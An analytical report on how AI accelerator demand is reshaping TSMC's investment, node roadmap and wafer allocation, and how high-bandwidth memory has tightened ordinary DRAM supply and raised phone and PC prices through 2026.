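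The result depends heavily on how one interprets TSMC's vague wording. If "close to mid-teens" means 14% and accelerator revenue grows by 55% a year, accelerators reach 41% of total revenue and account for 54% of its growth. If the starting share is 15% and accelerator revenue grows by 59% a year, they reach 50% of total revenue and account for 67% of its growth.

TSMC has also raised the forecast. In January 2025 it expected accelerator revenue to grow by about 45% a year and total revenue by about 20%. At those rates, accelerators would have made up 39% of revenue in 2029 and 55% of the growth in revenue. In July 2026 Wei said the outlook for AI was "stronger than what we said before", and in October he said the latest growth estimate "probably will be higher", as EconoTimes reported.

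A higher AI forecast may not mean a higher AI share, because TSMC's total revenue is also ahead of the forecast. In October the company expected 2026 revenue to grow about 44%, to roughly $176 billion. Growing at 25% a year from 2024, revenue would have reached that level only in 2027.

Accelerators' share of TSMC's growth in 2025 was much lower than the long-run forecast suggests. If "high-teens" means 17 to 19%, accelerators supplied between 23 and 33% of that growth. The whole HPC platform supplied about 78%, so around half of the growth came from HPC products outside TSMC's definition of an accelerator. These included parts for AI data centers as well as chips for PCs and other uses. Whether AI supplied most of the growth depends on how many of these products one counts as AI.

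### World chip sales and memory

Industry-wide statistics don't give AI's share directly. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, whose totals the US Semiconductor Industry Association publishes, classifies sales by type of chip, such as logic or memory. SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, breaks down equipment spending by region and type of factory. Analysts therefore have to estimate how much of each category is for AI.

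An estimate based on world chip sales also depends on which stage of the supply chain one measures. Epoch's $15.3 billion covers the wafers and packaging in the four designers' accelerators in 2025. HBM and other parts bring the component cost to about $52 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which covers nearly the same period, but that figure includes networking equipment, complete systems and Nvidia's large profit.

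AI's share of chip sales will therefore be much higher than its share of wafers. Sales are a good measure of who earns money from chips, but not of how much factory capacity other buyers could use if AI demand fell. Adding up every supplier's sales would also count some parts twice, since a memory maker sells HBM to Nvidia and Nvidia then sells it again inside an accelerator.

Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM would use about 22 to 28% of DRAM wafers. They calculated that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices in 2026 would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to about 7% of total DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. HBM must therefore be about 9% of all DRAM by capacity. Its share of wafers is higher because it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much with the newest generation, HBM4.

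AI's full share of DRAM wafers is higher, because AI servers also contain ordinary DRAM. In Nvidia's newest racks, each CPU has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. Non-AI servers also use large amounts of it, which makes AI demand hard to separate from the rest.

HBM's shares of DRAM revenue and wafers can move in opposite directions. At SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, HBM accounted for 40% of DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Prices for ordinary DRAM have since risen so sharply that, by March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found its profit margins close to or even above HBM's. HBM could therefore use a larger share of wafers in 2026 but bring in a smaller share of revenue. Wafer share better measures how much production capacity AI has taken from other memory buyers.

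### Bounding AI's share of capital expenditure

TSMC breaks down its capital budget by technology, not by customer. It would struggle to publish an AI share because it shifts production among N7, N5 and N3 as demand changes, and it is converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers. A machine that TSMC bought to make phone chips may later make accelerators. Memory makers have a similar problem because they can move DRAM capacity between HBM and ordinary memory.

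Even dividing investment by type of equipment is difficult. In July 2026 an analyst asked how much of TSMC's budget for packaging, testing and related work would go to packaging alone. Wei replied that TSMC could not be specific because it buys tools for whatever the current bottleneck is, which then included testers. The mix of buyers may also change in the years before a new factory's chips go on sale.

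Several assumptions nevertheless give limits for the 2026 budget, which has a midpoint of $62 billion.

| Assumption | AI's share of the 2026 budget |
|---|---|
| AI explains only the increase in the budget since January 2026 | 13% |
| AI uses new capacity in the same proportions as in 2025 | 17 to 24% |
| AI explains the whole increase in spending since 2024 | 52% |
| AI's share equals accelerators' forecast share of revenue growth to 2029 | 62% |
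| AI explains everything except specialty technologies | About 90% |

The lowest figure comes from a narrow reading of Wei's remark that the latest increase was all related to AI. TSMC had raised the midpoint by $8 billion since January. The estimate of 17 to 24% applies Epoch's figure for AI's share of advanced wafers (10%) to the budget for advanced processes, and its figure for AI's share of CoWoS (87%) to the packaging category. This estimate reasonably reflects who used TSMC's factories in 2025, but it ignores the rapid growth the company is building for.

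The 52% figure compares the 2026 budget with the $29.8 billion TSMC spent in 2024. It leaves out any AI-related spending in 2024, but it depends on the assumption that spending would have stayed flat without AI demand. That is doubtful, because newer nodes need more expensive equipment for the same capacity. Spending in 2024 was also below an earlier peak, which TSMC passed only in 2025, as Chiam and colleagues note.

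The 62% figure assumes that a dollar of accelerator revenue requires as much investment as a dollar of phone revenue. The amounts may be quite different, because Epoch's estimates suggest that more than half of what accelerator designers pay TSMC is for packaging, which uses different equipment from wafer production.

The highest estimate overstates AI's use, because phone companies will take many of the first N2 wafers. Excluding specialty technologies, however, misses some AI demand. Wei said in July that AI data centers had caused a shortage of power-management chips, which TSMC makes on decades-old processes.

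If TSMC stopped expecting AI to grow, it would most plausibly cut roughly half to two-thirds of its investment. Estimates based on current AI use understate this cut because TSMC decides how much to build based on the demand it expects in later years.

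## How AI orders shape leading-edge foundry investment and process plans

TSMC's executives have described how they decide what to build. In 2026, AI orders led them to enlarge their overall plan, build new factories for an older node and prepare a process mainly for data-center chips. AI buyers have had less influence on the main sequence of new nodes, which TSMC still designs for phones as well as AI chips.

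### From a cloud company's forecast to a factory

Cloud companies get most of their accelerators through chip designers, which order the wafers from TSMC. TSMC plans with both groups. It starts working with designers at least two to three years before production, so it knows which chips they intend to make. In January 2026 TSMC said that cloud companies were also asking it directly for capacity.

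Because Wei doesn't take the combined forecasts at face value, TSMC makes its own estimate of total demand, compares it with the requests and builds capacity for the demand it judges realistic. It publishes neither its estimate nor the total requested, so outsiders can't tell how much it discounts the requests.

When an analyst asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." He said careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC, and that he had spent three or four months questioning customers and cloud companies. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford what they wanted. Much of this evidence came from companies asking for more chips, so it is less reassuring than an independent estimate.

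TSMC also checks that customers will be able to install the chips, since a customer with unused accelerators may cut its next order. In January Wei said the company had looked at supplies of electricity, turbines, server racks and cooling systems. One cloud company told him that it had begun arranging power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the real bottleneck. By October TSMC was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at US data centers, according to 张. These inspections can reveal stalled construction, but they can't show whether a data center that opens on time will earn enough.

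After TSMC sets a budget, its board approves the money in installments. On August 11, 2026, it approved about $29.4 billion for advanced processes, packaging and other projects, 钛媒体 reported in *台积电1.6nm级A16工艺完成开发验证，目标Q4量产*. TSMC discusses its needs with toolmakers well in advance because they also need time to expand. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Wei expected the 2026 budget to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit coming in 2028 and 2029.

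TSMC's annual budget is better evidence of what it expects to sell than some of its larger promises, which are less firm. In July the company added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but it gave no schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

### A budget that has doubled in two years

| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
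|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122 | 34% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 60 to 64 | About 176 | 34 to 36% |

In January, TSMC set an initial 2026 budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it said it would spend close to the top of that range, and in July it raised the budget to its current level. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would need to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter to meet the plan.

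TSMC's capital expenditure has doubled but has stayed at about a third of revenue. AI has increased the company's sales, and its investment has grown roughly in line with them.

Capacity is also growing more slowly than spending. TSMC said in January that a given amount of N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3, and that A14 will cost even more. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call, also lists higher prices for tools, materials and labor, but attributes most of the spending to long-term demand.

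Banks expect TSMC's budget to keep growing. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, according to 张. TSMC has said only that its spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion it spent over the previous three years.

### New factories for an older node

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target, then invests in the next one. In April 2026 it announced an exception for N3, which had entered volume production in late 2022. It attributed the exception to strong demand for AI applications (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The company added a fourth fab to the plan in October.

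| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| First new fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second new fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

AI demand did not prompt all four projects. By January, TSMC had finished the Arizona building and was bringing its opening forward. It had also started the Japanese fab but had not yet announced which process the fab would use.

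Phone makers supported N3 through its least profitable years. TSMC expected the node's gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026, nearly four years after production began. Most AI designers adopted the node later, after TSMC had improved its yields and depreciated much of the original equipment.

On the January call, a UBS analyst observed that TSMC's nodes now keep earning high revenue into their fourth or fifth year, whereas revenue used to peak in the second or third. Wei explained that a second and third wave of customers now follows the first. AI buyers have been a large part of the later demand for N3. Longer sales raise a node's lifetime revenue, so TSMC can justify spending more on the next one.

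### Power from the back of the chip

The clearest case of AI influencing a process itself is A16, a version of N2 that delivers power through the back of the chip. In a conventional chip, the wires that carry power and signals share the layers above the transistors. Smaller transistors make these layers more crowded and increase the voltage lost in the wires (황, 2026, *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*). The loss equals the current multiplied by the wires' resistance, so it is worst in chips that draw a lot of current.

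An accelerator that uses 900 watts at 0.75 volts needs 1,200 amps of current. If its power wiring has a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm, the chip loses 0.024 volts, about 3% of its supply, and the wiring turns 29 watts into heat. A phone processor that uses 7.5 watts at the same voltage needs only 10 amps. Even if the accelerator has eight times the phone processor's area, it carries 15 times as much current per square millimeter.

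To make an A16 chip, TSMC builds the transistors and signal wiring, bonds that side to another wafer and thins the original silicon. It then adds power wiring on the back, with vertical contacts that reach the transistors directly. This allows thicker power wires and leaves the front free for signal wiring. Compared with N2P, an improved version of N2, A16 runs 8 to 10% faster at the same power, or uses 15 to 20% less power at the same speed.

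The extra steps make the process more expensive. A phone maker would pay more for every chip to solve a problem that is much milder in phone chips. TSMC recommends A16 for specific HPC products with complicated signal wiring and dense power networks. Supply-chain sources expect Nvidia to use A16 for Feynman, a generation of accelerators due in the second half of 2028, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技.

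A16's timing depends on its customers as well as on TSMC. The company's April roadmap moved the process from 2026 to 2027, although a TSMC executive said it would be ready for production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. Press reports in August put the start of volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026.

Backside power reached PCs before AI accelerators. Intel already ships it on its 18A process (Sean, 2026, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*), and the first 18A product was a laptop processor. AI demand helps explain why TSMC is aiming the technology at data centers first, but backside power can also be useful in PCs.

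### A14 and the shared roadmap

In *The Chip Insider®–Apple, Nvidia, and TSMC*, Hutcheson describes TSMC's April 2026 roadmap as the industry's first to split since the US chip industry published a national roadmap in 1992. One branch serves phones, where cost and power matter most, and the other serves AI and high-performance computing, where performance and heat matter most. He links the branches to TSMC's two largest customers.

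This division began before the generative AI boom. TSMC introduced N4X, a variant of its 5-nanometer technology for high-performance computing, in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It introduced N3X in 2023 and began volume production in 2025, according to its annual report. AI has increased demand for such variants and made larger changes to the process worthwhile.

The base version of A14 still serves both phone makers and data-center customers. Two variants follow a year later, in 2029. A13 shrinks each side of a chip by 3%, saving about 6% of its area, and lets customers reuse their A14 designs. These features suit phone processors, for which AnySilicon lists chip size, power efficiency and the reuse of proven designs as priorities. A12 adds backside power for AI and other high-performance chips. Data-center customers that want both A14's transistors and backside power must wait a year longer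 than phone makers, though they can use A16 in the meantime.

AI money has not brought A14 forward either. TSMC gave 2028 as the production date when it announced the node in April 2025, and it has kept that date. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage. Wei also said in October that more customers were involved than at that point in N2's development. So far, their interest has led TSMC to plan a larger node with more variants.

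TSMC also plans to wait until 2030 to adopt the newest lithography machines, known as High-NA EUV, which print finer features. It cites their cost and maturity. Each exposure covers only half the area that current machines can print. A phone processor fits easily, but a large accelerator die might have to be printed in two halves that line up exactly. This makes the machines a poor fit for some accelerators, even though accelerator buyers are among those who could best afford them.

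### How TSMC divides scarce wafers

In July 2026 Wei called the gap between demand and supply at TSMC's most advanced nodes "very big" but declined to give a figure. TSMC negotiates prices and quantities with each customer. If it auctioned its wafers, AI chip designers could outbid most other customers. Wei said that customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He also joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%.

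This restraint gives phone and PC companies some protection that they lack when buying memory, although it doesn't guarantee them enough wafers. TSMC said in April that it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers, but in a shortage someone has to decide which customers wait. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance supplies of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. The company hasn't published a rule for dividing wafers between those chips and phone processors.

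Until its new N3 fabs open, TSMC is relying partly on converting N5 equipment to N3, which is faster than building a fab because the two nodes share many types of tool. Assuming wafers stayed a constant share of TSMC's revenue, N3 sales rose about 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, while N5 sales barely changed.

Conversion leaves less capacity for N5 customers, although some of them also make AI chips. TSMC is also closing two fabs that use small, older wafer sizes and will use the space to support leading-edge production. It says its remaining fabs can fully supply the existing customers.

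Phone makers can release wafers to AI in two ways. When they move to N2, they free N3 capacity, and TSMC expects capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. They also need fewer wafers when AI demand makes memory more expensive and phone sales fall as a result. If one N3 wafer yields 500 working phone processors or 20 finished accelerators, making 25 million fewer phones frees 50,000 wafers. That is enough for a million accelerators, provided their designers can also get HBM and packaging.

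TSMC's sales offer some evidence that phone makers are buying fewer wafers. Its phone revenue was about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, close to its level a year earlier. Some phone makers were switching to more expensive N2 wafers, so they probably bought fewer wafers for the same money. The drop may be modest, because TSMC mainly supplies makers of expensive phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to memory prices. In January Wei said these customers had not changed their behavior, and in April he described the wider phone and PC market as only "a little bit softer".

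### Fewer, larger customers

On the July call, an analyst said that TSMC's five largest customers seemed to account for more of its business than ever, and asked about the risk. Wei replied that this was "not our concern" and that many new companies were entering the AI industry.

TSMC's accounts partly support him. Its two largest customers, almost certainly Apple and Nvidia, together brought in about 34% of revenue in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Apple's share fell by 5 percentage points while Nvidia's rose by 7, so TSMC came to depend less on a single phone company and more on AI.

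Counting TSMC's customers can also understate the risk. Nvidia, AMD and the designers of Google's and Amazon's chips compete with one another, but a few cloud companies pay for much of what they all make. If those companies cut their spending together, having several AI customers would give TSMC little protection.

The shortage has weakened large customers' ability to use their size to demand lower prices, and they can threaten to leave only if another foundry can make their chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

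### Samsung and Intel

AI has brought money to both of TSMC's main rivals, but much of it has not come from orders to make accelerators. Samsung can invest its large memory profits in its foundry even when the foundry lacks customers. The foundry's clearest AI order came from Tesla, which agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips, including its next AI processor, from Samsung's factory in Texas.

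Intel, in a weaker position, warned investors in July 2025 that it might stop developing 14A, the node after 18A, if it could not find a large outside customer. Within months the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. The Nvidia agreement covered joint products but did not commit Nvidia to having Intel make its GPUs. AI may also benefit Intel's factories by raising demand for Intel's own server processors.

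Neither Samsung nor Intel offers AI companies a quick way around the shortage. Wei said in January that a designer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process, and then one to two years to increase production. A company that chose either supplier in 2026 would therefore receive large volumes around 2029 to 2031. Some of TSMC's new fabs will have opened by then, although a customer might still want a second supplier.

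Intel has a better opening in packaging, because a customer can have TSMC make the processor dies and Intel assemble them. Analysts on TSMC's calls said that EMIB-T, Intel's alternative to CoWoS, was attracting AI customers. Wei welcomed the competition, since TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting its customers' growth and more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. AI demand could revive Intel's packaging business while strengthening TSMC's lead in making chips.

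Elon Musk has proposed building a new chip factory, called Terafab, as a more direct way to escape the shortage. In April Wei responded that there were no shortcuts in the foundry business. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory they shared.

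## How high-bandwidth memory reshaped the supply of ordinary memory

Memory makers showed much less restraint than TSMC, which chose not to charge as much as its shortage would have allowed. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the fourth quarter of 2026, contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose about sixfold, and sales of phones and PCs fell. HBM was a major cause, because it competes with ordinary DRAM for factory space and uses far more silicon per bit.

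### Why HBM and ordinary DRAM compete

Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same kind of wafer, in the same cleanrooms, with mostly the same machines. To make HBM, they also run vertical connections through each die, thin the dies and stack eight or more of them on a base die. A company with no spare cleanroom space can make more HBM only by making fewer wafers of something else, such as DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers.

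HBM needs more silicon per bit because it is built for speed. A DRAM die divides its storage cells into banks that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die, according to *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, a Tom's Hardware report on an August 2026 talk by Micron HBM designer Raghu Sreeramaneni. The data paths, power wiring and vertical connections that serve those banks take up a large area. Sreeramaneni confirmed the roughly threefold difference in wafer area per bit and said it grows with each generation.

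Suppose the industry starts 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM, each holding one unit of bits, and then moves 10 of them to HBM.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM bits | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| HBM bits | 0 | 3.3 | +3.3 units |
| Total bits | 100 | 93.3 | −6.7% |

The loss is proportionally larger when HBM already uses some of the wafers. If HBM starts with 25 of the 100 wafers, close to its estimated share in 2026, moving 10 more to HBM cuts ordinary output by 13%, from 75 units to 65. Total output, including HBM, falls by 8%.

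Ordinary DRAM output can still grow during such a shift, because each new process fits more bits on a wafer. If bits per wafer rose 20% in a year, moving 10 of the original 100 wafers to high-bandwidth memory would cut ordinary DRAM growth from 20% to 8%. Buyers who had planned on 20% more would face a shortage even though makers were producing more.

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, the same area could have provided 864 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 27 PCs with 32 gigabytes each.

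### How scarce DRAM raised the price of HBM

In May 2025, HBM buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers. Nvidia opened talks for its 2026 supply that month, and early prices for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce (2025). Bargaining power shifted toward suppliers in the third quarter, when cloud companies installed AI servers faster than expected and began stockpiling server DDR5.

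Memory makers usually agree HBM prices for a year at a time, so these prices did not keep up with the quarterly increases in ordinary DRAM prices (DRAMeXchange, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*, 2026). Suppose a wafer can yield either 3,000 gigabytes of DDR5 or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM. If DDR5 sells for $3 a gigabyte and HBM for $15, the DDR5 wafer brings in $9,000 and the HBM wafer $15,000. If DDR5 then rises to $5.80 while the HBM price stays fixed, the DDR5 wafer brings in $17,400 and becomes the better choice.

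In the first quarter of 2026, HBM similarly fell behind server DDR5 modules in both revenue per wafer and profit margin, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in August that HBM sold for about five times as much per bit as DDR5, but that ratio probably reflects older prices or different products. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit, so at five times the price it would still have earned more per wafer than DDR5.

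The reversal let memory makers credibly threaten to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM if an accelerator company refused to pay more for HBM. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) describes this mechanism using TrendForce's analysis. TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise severalfold in 2027. It forecast HBM4 prices of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the memory in one Rubin accelerator would cost between about $6,900 and $12,700.

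AI buyers are also having to economize on memory. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), managers said on SK Hynix's October earnings call that some customers were considering HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve. Twenty-four dies make two twelve-layer stacks or three eight-layer ones, so shorter stacks let a customer build more accelerators, each with less memory.

### AI demand for ordinary DRAM and flash

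AI data centers also buy large amounts of ordinary memory. As a language model works through a long text, it stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. AI agents need more of this storage because they call the model repeatedly during a task. In May 2026, TrendForce (2026) cited this greater need when it raised its forecast for that year's memory market from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion.

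AI agents also run ordinary software on servers without accelerators. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that cloud companies and server makers ordered more DDR5 for such servers in late 2026. AI therefore accounts for some of the demand for memory in general-purpose servers.

Flash memory prices suggest that AI demand as a whole, of which HBM is one part, is making memory more expensive. Flash stores files when the power is off. HBM contains no flash, and flash uses a different manufacturing process from DRAM, so HBM's demand for wafers alone should have raised flash prices much less than DRAM prices. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast larger increases for flash in the second quarter, at 70 to 75%, than for ordinary DRAM, at 58 to 63%. It attributed the flash increases to AI and data centers.

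The price increases have shifted chip revenue toward memory. Gartner (2026) forecast that memory revenue would rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, increasing its share of chip revenue from 27% to 54%. Memory would account for about 83% of the growth in total chip sales. Makers could not increase output almost fourfold in a year, so most of the increase in revenue must come from higher prices. Phone and PC buyers also pay these prices, which helps fund memory makers' expansion.

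Expensive memory may also slow the construction of AI data centers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that capital expenditure at the major cloud companies would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend about $93 on memory in 2026 and $202 in 2027. Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall from about $105 to $95 even as total spending grew.

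### SK Hynix's results and long-term agreements

For the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier. Although the company leads in HBM, sales of server DDR5 drove the growth, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

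SK Hynix's share of world HBM revenue fell to 50% in the second quarter from 64% a year earlier, while Samsung had 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). (Shares total 101% because of rounding.) Samsung's gains could make HBM cheaper by increasing competition, but its additional HBM still takes up wafers that could have become ordinary DRAM.

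SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the biggest cloud companies. The agreements typically last five years and cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices follow the market within a range that each customer has accepted, and customers pay deposits. The company's managers said that, counting volumes still under negotiation, it had effectively sold out of DRAM and HBM through 2029.

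Such agreements leave other buyers more exposed to shortages. Suppose buyers want 105 units of memory, makers can produce 100, and customers with agreements have reserved 50. The other buyers want 55 units but can get only 50, so they are short by 9%, while the whole market is short by less than 5%. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expects the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as makers sign more of these agreements.

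SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. In October 2025, it expected HBM to remain tight only through 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027*, 2025). The company knows its customers' plans in detail, but it also benefits when they believe memory will remain scarce, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts. Investors seem less convinced, as its shares were still just over 50% below their peak that year after rising 10.9% on the day of the results (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

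### Higher prices for phones and PCs

The table combines TrendForce's figures for quarterly changes in ordinary DRAM contract prices, taken from SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025), Tom's Hardware, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The index uses the midpoint of each range, and the fourth-quarter figures for 2025 and 2026 are forecasts.

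| Quarter | Increase from previous quarter | Price index (third quarter of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45 to 50% | 148 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90 to 95% | 284 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58 to 63% | 456 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13 to 18% | 526 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10 to 15% | 592 |

Price increases slowed in the third quarter, but Tom's Hardware attributes this to device makers reaching the limit of how much of the cost they could pass on to customers, not to better supply.

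Phone shipments have fallen steeply, which IDC blames on memory costs. It counted 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier, and expects no recovery before 2028 (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Counterpoint estimated a 20% fall, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012 (Rojas, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*, 2026). The research firm Omdia found a 20% drop too, after a 6% decline in the second quarter. Depending on the estimate, companies shipped about 64 million to 72 million fewer phones than in the same quarter of 2025.

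Buyers of cheap phones lost the most. Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell 5%, while Xiaomi's fell 29% and OPPO's 39%, according to Omdia figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. A $50 increase in memory costs would raise the price of a $1,000 phone by 5% but that of a $150 phone by a third. Manufacturers therefore made fewer low-margin phones, and higher prices hurt demand most in emerging markets.

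HP told investors in February 2026 that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier. If the other parts cost the same, the total cost rose by about 26–31%. Gartner expected PC shipments to fall more than 10% in 2026. A common 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $392 in August, compared with $110–140 a year earlier.

PC makers may face even tighter supply in 2027. They received the volumes they had arranged for 2026, but memory makers are moving more capacity to servers, according to 蘇. Graphics memory is also scarce. Suppliers are phasing out GDDR6, an older type, and are making server DRAM with the advanced production capacity they would need for more GDDR7.

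Micron has left part of the consumer market. In December 2025 it announced it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and storage to consumers for 29 years, and stop shipments by the end of February 2026. It said AI-driven data-center growth had caused a surge in demand and it wanted to improve supply for larger, strategic customers. Consumers can still buy memory modules from other brands, but most of those brands get their DRAM chips from Micron, Samsung or SK Hynix.

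Micron still sells memory to PC makers, and very profitably. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, its client business was the only unit that shipped less memory in the quarter when the client margin reached 88%. Weak demand for PCs may explain some of the decline, but low profits are an unlikely explanation at that margin. Micron had good reason to favor data-center customers that would commit to large orders years ahead.

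### Other causes of the shortage

Memory makers also entered the AI boom with little spare capacity. They cut investment during the slump of 2023, when they were losing money heavily. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it would reduce the next year's investment by more than half, and Micron's capital spending fell from about $12 billion in fiscal 2022 to about $7 billion in fiscal 2023. Projects that the companies postponed in 2023 could have been producing memory by 2026.

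The cuts alone had not created a shortage by May 2025, when Nvidia could still negotiate lower HBM prices, but they left the industry less able to respond when demand surged a few months later. DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the shortfall at only 1 to 2% of DRAM demand in 2026. A company can't sell a server or phone without memory, so buyers will pay far more rather than go without it. A few percent more capacity might therefore have prevented much of the price increase, unless AI buyers had taken that as well.

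SK Hynix's managers reported a much larger gap, with customers wanting more than twice what the company could supply. Their figure may overstate the shortage because it counts requests to one supplier, and a worried customer may ask several suppliers for the same memory. TrendForce's figure probably understates the shortage, because phone makers had already reduced production in response to high prices. Buyers would have wanted considerably more memory at 2025 prices.

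Some of the demand came from stockpiling. Cloud companies increased their DDR5 inventories in late 2025, and PC makers kept buying a year later because they expected less supply in 2027. Stockpiling makes a shortage worse, but it can reverse quickly once buyers believe supplies are secure.

Cloud companies had also invested heavily in accelerators but too little in the computers that support them, according to Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory business (Cutress, 2026, *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory*). The companies then needed both at about the same time. If he is right, some of the 2026 demand was a backlog that will eventually clear. He also said it would take three years to know whether this was another of the memory industry's cycles.

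Memory makers have reason to expand cautiously, since they have often built too much capacity during booms and suffered when prices collapsed. SK Hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion won in 2025. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was twice the 2026 budget. At the end of that quarter, it held 98.7 trillion won more in cash than it owed in debt, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). A lack of money therefore does not limit its expansion, and even a much larger budget would have produced little extra memory in 2026.

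### When new factories will add supply

Until new buildings are ready, memory makers are increasing output at existing fabs by adding equipment, moving to newer processes and switching between products less often. DRAMeXchange expects the new capacity planned for 2027 to add little output before the second half of that year and substantial amounts only in 2028.

| Project | Expected timing |
|---|---|
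| SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| Fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, that Micron is buying from PSMC | Additional DRAM in 2027 |
| First phase of SK Hynix's Yongin site, South Korea | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Micron's first new fab in Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027, as planned in December 2025 |
| Samsung's P5 fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Start of operation in 2028, as planned in November 2025 |

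Much of the new capacity will not go to ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix is equipping its M15X fab to make more HBM4. Its managers warned that more investment and more fabs would not necessarily increase supply, because HBM needs more production resources per bit and new manufacturing processes add fewer bits than earlier ones did. The company plans to increase investment significantly in 2027 but says it can adjust the amount and timing, so falling AI orders could delay some of the expected supply.

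In November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise more slowly through 2027 but not fall. It expected increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Together, these would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier.

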